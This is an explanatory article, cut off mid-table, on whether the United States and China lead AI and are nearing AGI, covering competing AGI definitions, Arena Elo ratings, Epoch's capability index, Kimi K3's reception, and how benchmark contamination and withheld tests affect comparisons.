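# Whether the United States and China lead AI and are approaching artificial general intelligence

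## The claim and the meanings of artificial general intelligence

News reports, think tanks and government officials often describe the United States and China as the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and many add that both are approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but people disagree about what such a system would have to do. These claims mainly concern OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

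The claim appears in weaker and stronger forms. In September 2026 the Associated Press wrote, in a story ABC News ran as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), that China "has been rapidly catching up as an AI superpower" after years in which the United States had outpaced every other country. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published a few weeks earlier by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the balance of power between the two countries. The fullest version appeared a year earlier in RAND's edited volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Its summary opens by stating that humanity is approaching the capacity to develop AGI and that the race between "leading" AI powers, above all the United States and China, is likely to intensify.

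The claim has three parts. The first is that the United States and China lead all other countries in AI, the second is that their systems are near general intelligence, and the third is that the evidence people cite, from test scores to humanoid robots, shows it.

Two countries can be far ahead of the rest in AI and still be far from AGI, because a lead compares countries with each other, while nearness to AGI compares a machine with a person. That was roughly the position in 2017, when the United States and China had more AI companies than anyone else and nobody had a system that could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary topic. One country can also be near AGI while the other only follows. Stokes, in the CNAS study, describes four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. In the middle two phases, the United States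 and China could still rank first and second in the world while being at very different distances from AGI.

The two parts of the claim are connected in one way. If an American system were near AGI, and Chinese models reached the same scores a few months after American ones, China would probably be near it too. But this inference only works if the scores track general ability and the gap stays the same. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap between the two countries' models is "narrow and fragile", according to ABC News.

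Some of the literature assumes parts of the claim rather than supporting them. Stokes stipulates a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no judgment about whether or when it will emerge. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between two primary actors, the United States and China. Root chose the number of players, so the paper is not evidence that other countries have no chance of winning. In *Humanoid Robots* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes American and Chinese firms as leading the rapid development of humanoid robots. This is a finding rather than an assumption, but it is about one industry, and applying it to general intelligence requires a further argument.

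### How developers build and measure frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, the developer trains the network on an enormous amount of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and a training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

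The model produced by this stage continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further on tasks. They give it good answers to imitate and have people or other models rate the answers it produces. They also set it problems whose results a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, and reinforce whatever led to the successful attempts. Finally, they connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, and to surrounding software (a "harness") that lets it act over many steps.

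Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the prediction stage, a common rule of thumb is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks. This is why comparisons of countries focus on chips and money. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, attributes recent progress to better algorithms as well as to more compute, data and parameters. It also describes a disagreement between people who expect a few more years of such scaling to reach AGI and people who think AGI needs fundamentally new approaches.

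Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Chinese companies have lately released increasingly capable open-weight models, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed. Outsiders with enough hardware can test an open-weight model themselves, but they can reach a closed one only through its developer's service, and they do not see unreleased models at all.

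Most comparisons between models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score depends on more than the model. If the questions are public, a developer may have trained on them, knowingly or not. The harness, the software used to run the model on the test, can also change the score a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

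### What would count as AGI

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, pointed out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that, in the same month, Google DeepMind was describing AGI as close.

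Definitions of AGI differ enough to explain the disagreement, so these people may not disagree about any fact. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) recount in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, using a loose definition, argued that the large language models of 2023 were already AGIs. One of the definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is much stricter and requires an AI to outperform the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill.

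The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", so the term has been associated with rivalry between states from the start. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which mainly proposes a way to test for AGI in its broadest common meaning, the full range of human cognitive abilities.

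Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses AGI in that full-range sense and has also proposed an "Einstein Test". In this test, a system trained only on what was known in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Passing would be spectacular, but it would demonstrate one very rare ability and leave the rest of the range untested.

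Burnell and colleagues' method covers more ground. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements and computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The AI system and a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions. The people should be demographically representative adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the tasks should be private so that developers cannot train on them. The resulting profile gives the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the sample on each. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers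 would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

A profile shows a weakness in one faculty that an average would hide, but much of the test needed to produce one does not exist yet. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also judged that earlier efforts, including a scored definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, neither covered the breadth of human cognition nor compared systems with people robustly enough.

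DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg's test has two stages. The system must first pass a suite of all typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system's details must then search for months without finding a weak point. The second stage is probably harder, since a test suite contains only the tasks its makers thought of.

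In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AGI claims, objects to a similar wording from Legg, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". He calls it a "subtle redefinition" that moves the goal posts from what he and Legg had publicly discussed the year before. Typical performance is a lower bar than the whole human range, but once each threshold has its own name, much of the disagreement is about which one should be called AGI without a qualifier.

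OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system would meet this definition if, in a trial on a representative sample of paid work, it outperformed the people who do that work on most of it. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had earlier proposed a similar "employment test", which MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes. Morris and colleagues argue that such a trial should be enough, even if companies have not replaced their staff, because laws and customs can keep a capable system out of a job. Other definitions require economic results. METR lists one based on $100 billion in profits and another based on 10% growth in world output.

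Whether OpenAI's "work" includes manual work is unclear. Morris and colleagues infer that the company did not mean to include robots, because it shut its robotics division in 2021, but this is thin evidence for the meaning of a sentence written three years earlier. OpenAI has since treated the term AGI more loosely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

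Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, prefer to measure artificial general intelligence on a scale rather than by a single threshold. They grade systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). They consider a system general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

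| Level | Performance threshold | Example of a narrow system | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
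| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by its minimum performance over most tasks, so excelling in a few fields does not raise its rating. They think "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier definitions. OpenAI's threshold is closer to "Exceptional AGI". To qualify for a level, a system must pass most of a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Testers can rule it out just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Morris and colleagues did not build the benchmark and declined to set a pass mark, though they expected it to be very high and probably short of 100%.

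The two DeepMind papers compare AI systems with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues measure a system against adults who have the skill in question, so its English is compared only with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use a cross-section of educated adults. "Above the human median" can therefore mean quite different levels of skill. For example, a mediocre translator of Portuguese would beat nearly all of a random sample of Americans but could still lose to half of all translators.

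Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the scheme for treating generality as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of it instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents the two proposals side by side. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades families of AGI definitions against a set of criteria, rates the levels highly for making generality explicit and for treating autonomy separately. It marks them down because there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and notes that those choices remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

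Some definitions of AGI require a body. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested a coffee test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. Goertzel proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI presents both as tests of AGI. Marcus's list of five tasks includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) sets out the most systematic version, with five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a robot reliably completes a single useful task, such as grasping an object. At the highest, an all-purpose robot meets a wide range of people's daily needs.

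Arguments about AGI can treat a physical body as part of the goal or only as a means of reaching it. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese interest in robots, drones and vehicles as a pathway to AGI. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skill for AGI, and say only that it would make a system more general. They do allow that a system may need experience of the physical world to acquire some kinds of knowledge.

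### A theorem prover that cannot clear a table

A general-purpose language model might prove theorems that mathematicians had left open and still be unable to clear a dinner table. Proving such theorems is no longer far-fetched. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it.

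Such a model satisfies the loosest definitions. If it can also converse and write about as well as the chatbots of 2023, it is at least an "Emerging AGI", and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have counted it as AGI. Its mathematics alone would be good grounds for rating it "Superhuman" on the narrow side of the table. It fails the definitions that need a body, because it cannot make coffee or cook in a stranger's kitchen, and it does not reach even Wang and Sun's lowest level.

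Neither fact bears much on Legg's minimal AGI. A minimal AGI need not prove open theorems, because most people cannot, or clear a table, because that is mostly physical. Whether a system qualifies depends on many ordinary tasks, such as following a long conversation, learning a new office routine or noticing that a colleague is annoyed. For full AGI, AGI in Hassabis's sense and "Competent AGI", the proofs are strong evidence about reasoning and problem solving but weak evidence about the other faculties. All three therefore remain undecided.

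OpenAI's definition also leaves the model's status undecided, but because it is unclear whether manual jobs count. The table is irrelevant if they do not. If they do, a machine without hands would have to outperform people at nearly all other work, since a great deal of paid work consists of moving things and very little consists of proving theorems.

The reason a model fails to clear the table also matters, because part of the job is cognitive. Someone has to see which glass is about to tip and work out what to carry first. One could test this by letting the model watch through a camera and direct a person who follows its instructions exactly. If the table ends up clear, the model lacked only hands, but if the plates end up on the floor, it probably failed at perception or planning, and that should count against it even under a definition that leaves out bodies. The ten faculties of Burnell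 and colleagues make the division between cognitive and physical ability even less clear, because they include motor movements among the outputs under "generation".

OpenAI says the system that generated the Navier–Stokes proof was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and the AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. This caution applies even more to countries. These definitions require a single system, and a country with a theorem prover in one laboratory and a capable robot in another does not have one that can do both.

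### How the two-power picture formed

In 2017 people compared the two countries by counting firms and researchers. Borak, in *China or America*, reported figures for June of that year from Tencent News and the start-up database IT Juzi. Of the world's 2,542 AI companies, the United States had 42% and China 23%, the two largest shares. American investment was 1.54 times the Chinese total. The American talent pool was about 78,000 people and the Chinese pool 39,200, and 16 of the world's top 20 universities for AI had American affiliations. Borak called the United States the definite champion and China its biggest rival. The comparison did not cover AGI or include any test of what the two countries' systems could do.

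The comparison shifted to the models themselves in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It was more cost-effective than similar American models, and its release upset stock markets around the world. In the same month, the *AGI Memo* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, placed AGI in the context of competition between the world's two largest economies. It called for national "moonshot" programs, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to drive work on AGI. By April, CNAS (2025) was calling the contest over AI the defining technological rivalry of a generation.

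Not everyone has accepted the part of the claim about AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission, arguing that the term lacks a clear definition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) treats the "race to AGI" as an American obsession. In CNAS's study, Stokes takes the more qualified view that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

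Several Chinese releases in 2026 added support for the claim that the United States and China lead AI. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. ABC News reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world soon after its release, and that it had slipped to ninth by mid-September.

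## Public leaderboards comparing American and Chinese models

A leaderboard is a public ranking that its operators update whenever a new model comes out, so a fall like Kimi K3's, from third place to ninth in two months, is normal. Most of the quoted figures for the gap between American and Chinese models come from Arena, which ranks models by human votes, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or LiveBench, a set of questions that a program grades. These figures appear to disagree, with reports in 2026 putting the gap at 3%, a few weeks, and about half a year.

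### Arena and Elo ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote.

Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system it borrowed from chess, by finding the ratings whose differences best reproduce the votes. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

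$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model with a 400-point lead has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings, so Arena could add 500 points to every model without changing any prediction. A rating also doesn't show how close a model is to human ability, because Arena compares models only with each other.

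The most quoted finding about the two countries rests on these ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The formula turns these 39 points into votes:

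$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

Claude would win about 56% of the votes. For comparison, in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, then the best open-weight model, by 174 points. People who used both noticed a large difference, but a lead of that size means winning only 73% of votes.

Stanford HAI published the 39-point lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage means very little because an Elo scale has no true zero. Subtracting 1,000 from both ratings would raise it to 8.4% (39 divided by 464) without changing the expected votes. The report also gives two percentages for Claude Opus 4.6's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5. It is 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in the body, presumably because one calculation divides by the higher rating and the other by the lower.

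"Effectively closed" reasonably describes what a typical voter would notice, but it describes the trend less well. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 scored 1,405, a difference that corresponds to 51% of votes for the American model. The gap had nearly vanished a year before the report came out, and by March 2026 it had partly reopened, although it was still far smaller than in 2023.

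### The Epoch Capabilities Index and lags in months

Months are easier to interpret than Elo points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in months with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page. Simply averaging the benchmarks would not work, because few models have taken all of them and some are much harder than others. Epoch uses Item Response Theory instead, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the model behind it, which in symbols is roughly

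$$\text{score of model } i \text{ on benchmark } j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope $a_j$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. A program fits all these numbers together so that the formula matches the observed scores as closely as possible. A score of 60% therefore counts for more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, and a model isn't penalized for benchmarks it wasn't tested on. The zero of this scale is also arbitrary (Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but this doesn't affect the lag, which is calculated from dates.

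For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch averages the lags over all days. In Epoch's scores from May 2026, for example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. The best American score had been about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its release day. The lag then grows by one day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, so it depends partly on release dates.

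Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Every model at the frontier of the index over this period was American. The figure is getting old, however, because the latest models in the table behind it, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from December 2025. Epoch AI notes there that no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. By May 2026, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 both scored above o3, and K2.6 also scored above GPT-5.

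Epoch AI more recently found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This figure compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country, but it is close to a comparison of the two countries because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. It leaves out China's closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

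Epoch's estimates of seven months and then four are not evidence that the Chinese lag fell, because Epoch counted more leniently the second time. For the second estimate, it resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index for each resample, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag was six months. An earlier Epoch analysis had put the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on Epoch's own comparison the open-weight lag has grown slightly.

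The gap in points supports the longer estimate. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from one to the other.

### Kimi K3 and the claims of parity

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July, and the American and British governments assessed the model jointly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

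Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see, in first place. It scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year" (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*).

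Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further, opening with the statement that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The test results it cited came from Arena's front-end ranking and its general text ranking, where K3 placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, called the front-end result "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

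Votes on front-end code are weak evidence for a claim about AI in general. K3 led Claude Fable 5 by 48 points, equivalent to winning 57% of votes. The Decoder called this a wide margin, yet a few months earlier Stanford HAI had treated an American lead of 39 points on Arena's text ranking as negligible. The rankings cover different tasks but use the same formula, so it is hard to see why such similar leads should be described so differently.

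Moonshot's announcement said that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Kimi K3* and collects many of the objections there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, answered the Axios headline with "No it didn't", though he called the model impressive. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, thought K3 was roughly where the existing trend predicted. Mowshowitz estimated a lag of at least four months and probably six. He noted that Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than the American models use in similar tests. He expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than its scores suggested.

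Other estimates depended on which part of the model people looked at. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a gap of about eight months, based mainly on the quality of K3's pretraining (the text-prediction stage). Mowshowitz agreed that pretraining was further behind than the later stages, where distillation had helped. Nathan Lambert, who follows open-weight models closely, argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

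scaling01 showed how both "weeks" and "months" could come from the same model in the same week. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, which gives a lag of about a month and a half. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated an unofficial score of 155.5 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2) from Epoch's first test results and Moonshot's own. That placed K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

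Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Before Epoch's results were available, scaling01 estimated K3's ECI at 158.3 by converting its Artificial Analysis score. K3 then proved weak at hard mathematics. The Decoder reported that it scored about 39% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included 24 on vision and agents but none of the serious mathematics tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It would have compared less well on a list with more mathematics and would have ranked first on one limited to web design.

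All of these lags measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward lag measures how long a Chinese model will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 extrapolated the Chinese trend on the ECI to the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, and got March 2027, 11 months after its release. The steeper individual trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026, just under nine months after the release. If American progress is speeding up, the forward lag will be longer than the backward one, so a Chinese model can be "five months behind" and still need most of a year to catch up. These forecasts are based on a few data points, and one surprising release would change them.

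### Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages

Figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, seem to show China steadily catching up. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the 12 months to mid-2026, fell to 9% in May and reached 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, also from Bloomberg Intelligence.

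The October figure compares the best score from each country on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. The June figure probably has the same basis, since reports on it refer to LiveBench's ranking.

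Unlike an Elo rating, a LiveBench score has a real zero, so the percentage difference between two scores is meaningful, but its size depends on whether one counts points earned or points missed. The DeepSeek model missed 18.9 points and the Anthropic model 16.6, which makes the Chinese model's shortfall 14% larger. Comparing only the best models also leaves out lower-ranked models. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to 凤凰网.

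The trend is more informative than any single percentage. The gap fell from about 15% to 3% within a year on one benchmark where the leader still has 17 points to gain, which is decent evidence that Chinese models improved faster than American ones on questions of that kind. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that Chinese models lagged by two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that the lag had since shrunk to two or three months, which is shorter than nearly all the ECI estimates. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, called the two countries' models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but said Chinese models were weaker at more demanding reasoning and tool use.

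### Why a small gap in scores can be a gap of several months

A lag in months is roughly the difference in scores divided by the leader's rate of improvement, so a small difference can mean a long lag if the leader improves slowly. On Arena, the top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point difference between the two countries corresponds to a little over five months. This estimate is rough because the ratings jump with each release, but it falls within Epoch's range. Stanford HAI, which called the gap effectively closed, and Epoch, which measures it at several months, are probably describing about the same gap.

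Voters see only part of what separates two models. Most people do not bring very hard problems to a chatbot, and on an easy request two good models write equally good answers. Suppose, for illustration, that this is true of 80% of requests, so that the votes on them split evenly, and that on the hard 20% the better model wins four times out of five. Its overall share is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

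which is the American lead of March 2026. A uniform but slight advantage would produce the same 56%. A company that needs help with its hardest problems would care a lot about which of these is true, and the rating cannot tell it.

Benchmarks with fixed answers have a similar problem, which researchers call saturation. When models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose two models have ECI scores of 150 and 158, and a benchmark has a hypothetical slope of 0.1. If the benchmark's difficulty is 120, the formula gives scores of 95% and 98%. If its difficulty is 154, they score 40% and 60%. A news report could describe the first result as near-parity and the second as a large gap, even though the models are the same. FrontierMath showed a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models because it was hard enough that K3 had not saturated it.

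Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of questions invalid. The 42% is for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and is probably the share of bad questions among the 50 that a statistical method flagged as most suspicious, because the axis of the accompanying chart is labelled "Precision@50". The share in the whole test would then be much lower. But even a few percent of invalid questions matter when the difference between the two countries is 3%.

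Arena's rankings also depend on voters' taste, and people tend to like answers that are long, well formatted and friendly. Stanford HAI used the ratings that adjust for style, which helps, but adjusting for length and layout doesn't correct for voters who prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Taste is a large part of front-end coding, so a vote for the more attractive web page is a fair measure of web design, but it is weak evidence of whether another programmer could maintain the code.

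Developers can also prepare their models for the tests, and training on the test questions is called contamination. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards and suggested it may have trained on test data, which Meta disputed. An analysis by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Stanford HAI, raises the concern that developers may be able to test several variants privately on Arena, and that some have more access than others to the data the site produces. Training on this data improves results on tests derived from Arena.

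A developer can raise its rating by entering several variants and keeping the highest score, even if none of them is better than the others. If it enters ten equally good variants, and chance moves each measured rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, which is a sizeable part of a 39-point gap.

Both American and Chinese developers can do all of this, so the direction of the bias is not obvious. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the Chinese lag is more likely too short than too long. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Other effects could make the lag look too long. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has no score in Epoch's table for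 May 2026, and leaving out a Chinese model can only lengthen the measured lag. Yu also told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks, which a mostly English test would not show. These effects seem smaller than the two Epoch names, but nobody has measured all of them together.

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks public benchmarks are becoming less useful for measuring how good a model is, and that the difference at the frontier is noticeable mainly to people with very hard problems. Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. Ball's employer benefits if people believe its lead is larger than the scores suggest, but the FrontierMath result gives his view some support.

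## Tests whose questions the developers have not seen

A withheld test keeps its questions, or only its answers, private to prevent developers from training on them. Testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers, whereas testers can run an open-weight model themselves. American models are more often closed than Chinese ones, so American companies have more chances to see secret questions, though a question is much less useful without its answer.

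If Chinese developers prepared for public tests more heavily than American developers did, the gap between the two countries' scores should widen when the questions are secret. In 2026 it widened in both a US government evaluation and the Artificial Analysis index. But the secret tests were also harder than most of the public ones, which would have widened the gap anyway.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

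The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It called the model the most capable Chinese model it had tested and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains, and two of the benchmarks were withheld. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which the model rewrites a working command-line program in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

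| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (withheld) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
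| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (withheld) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
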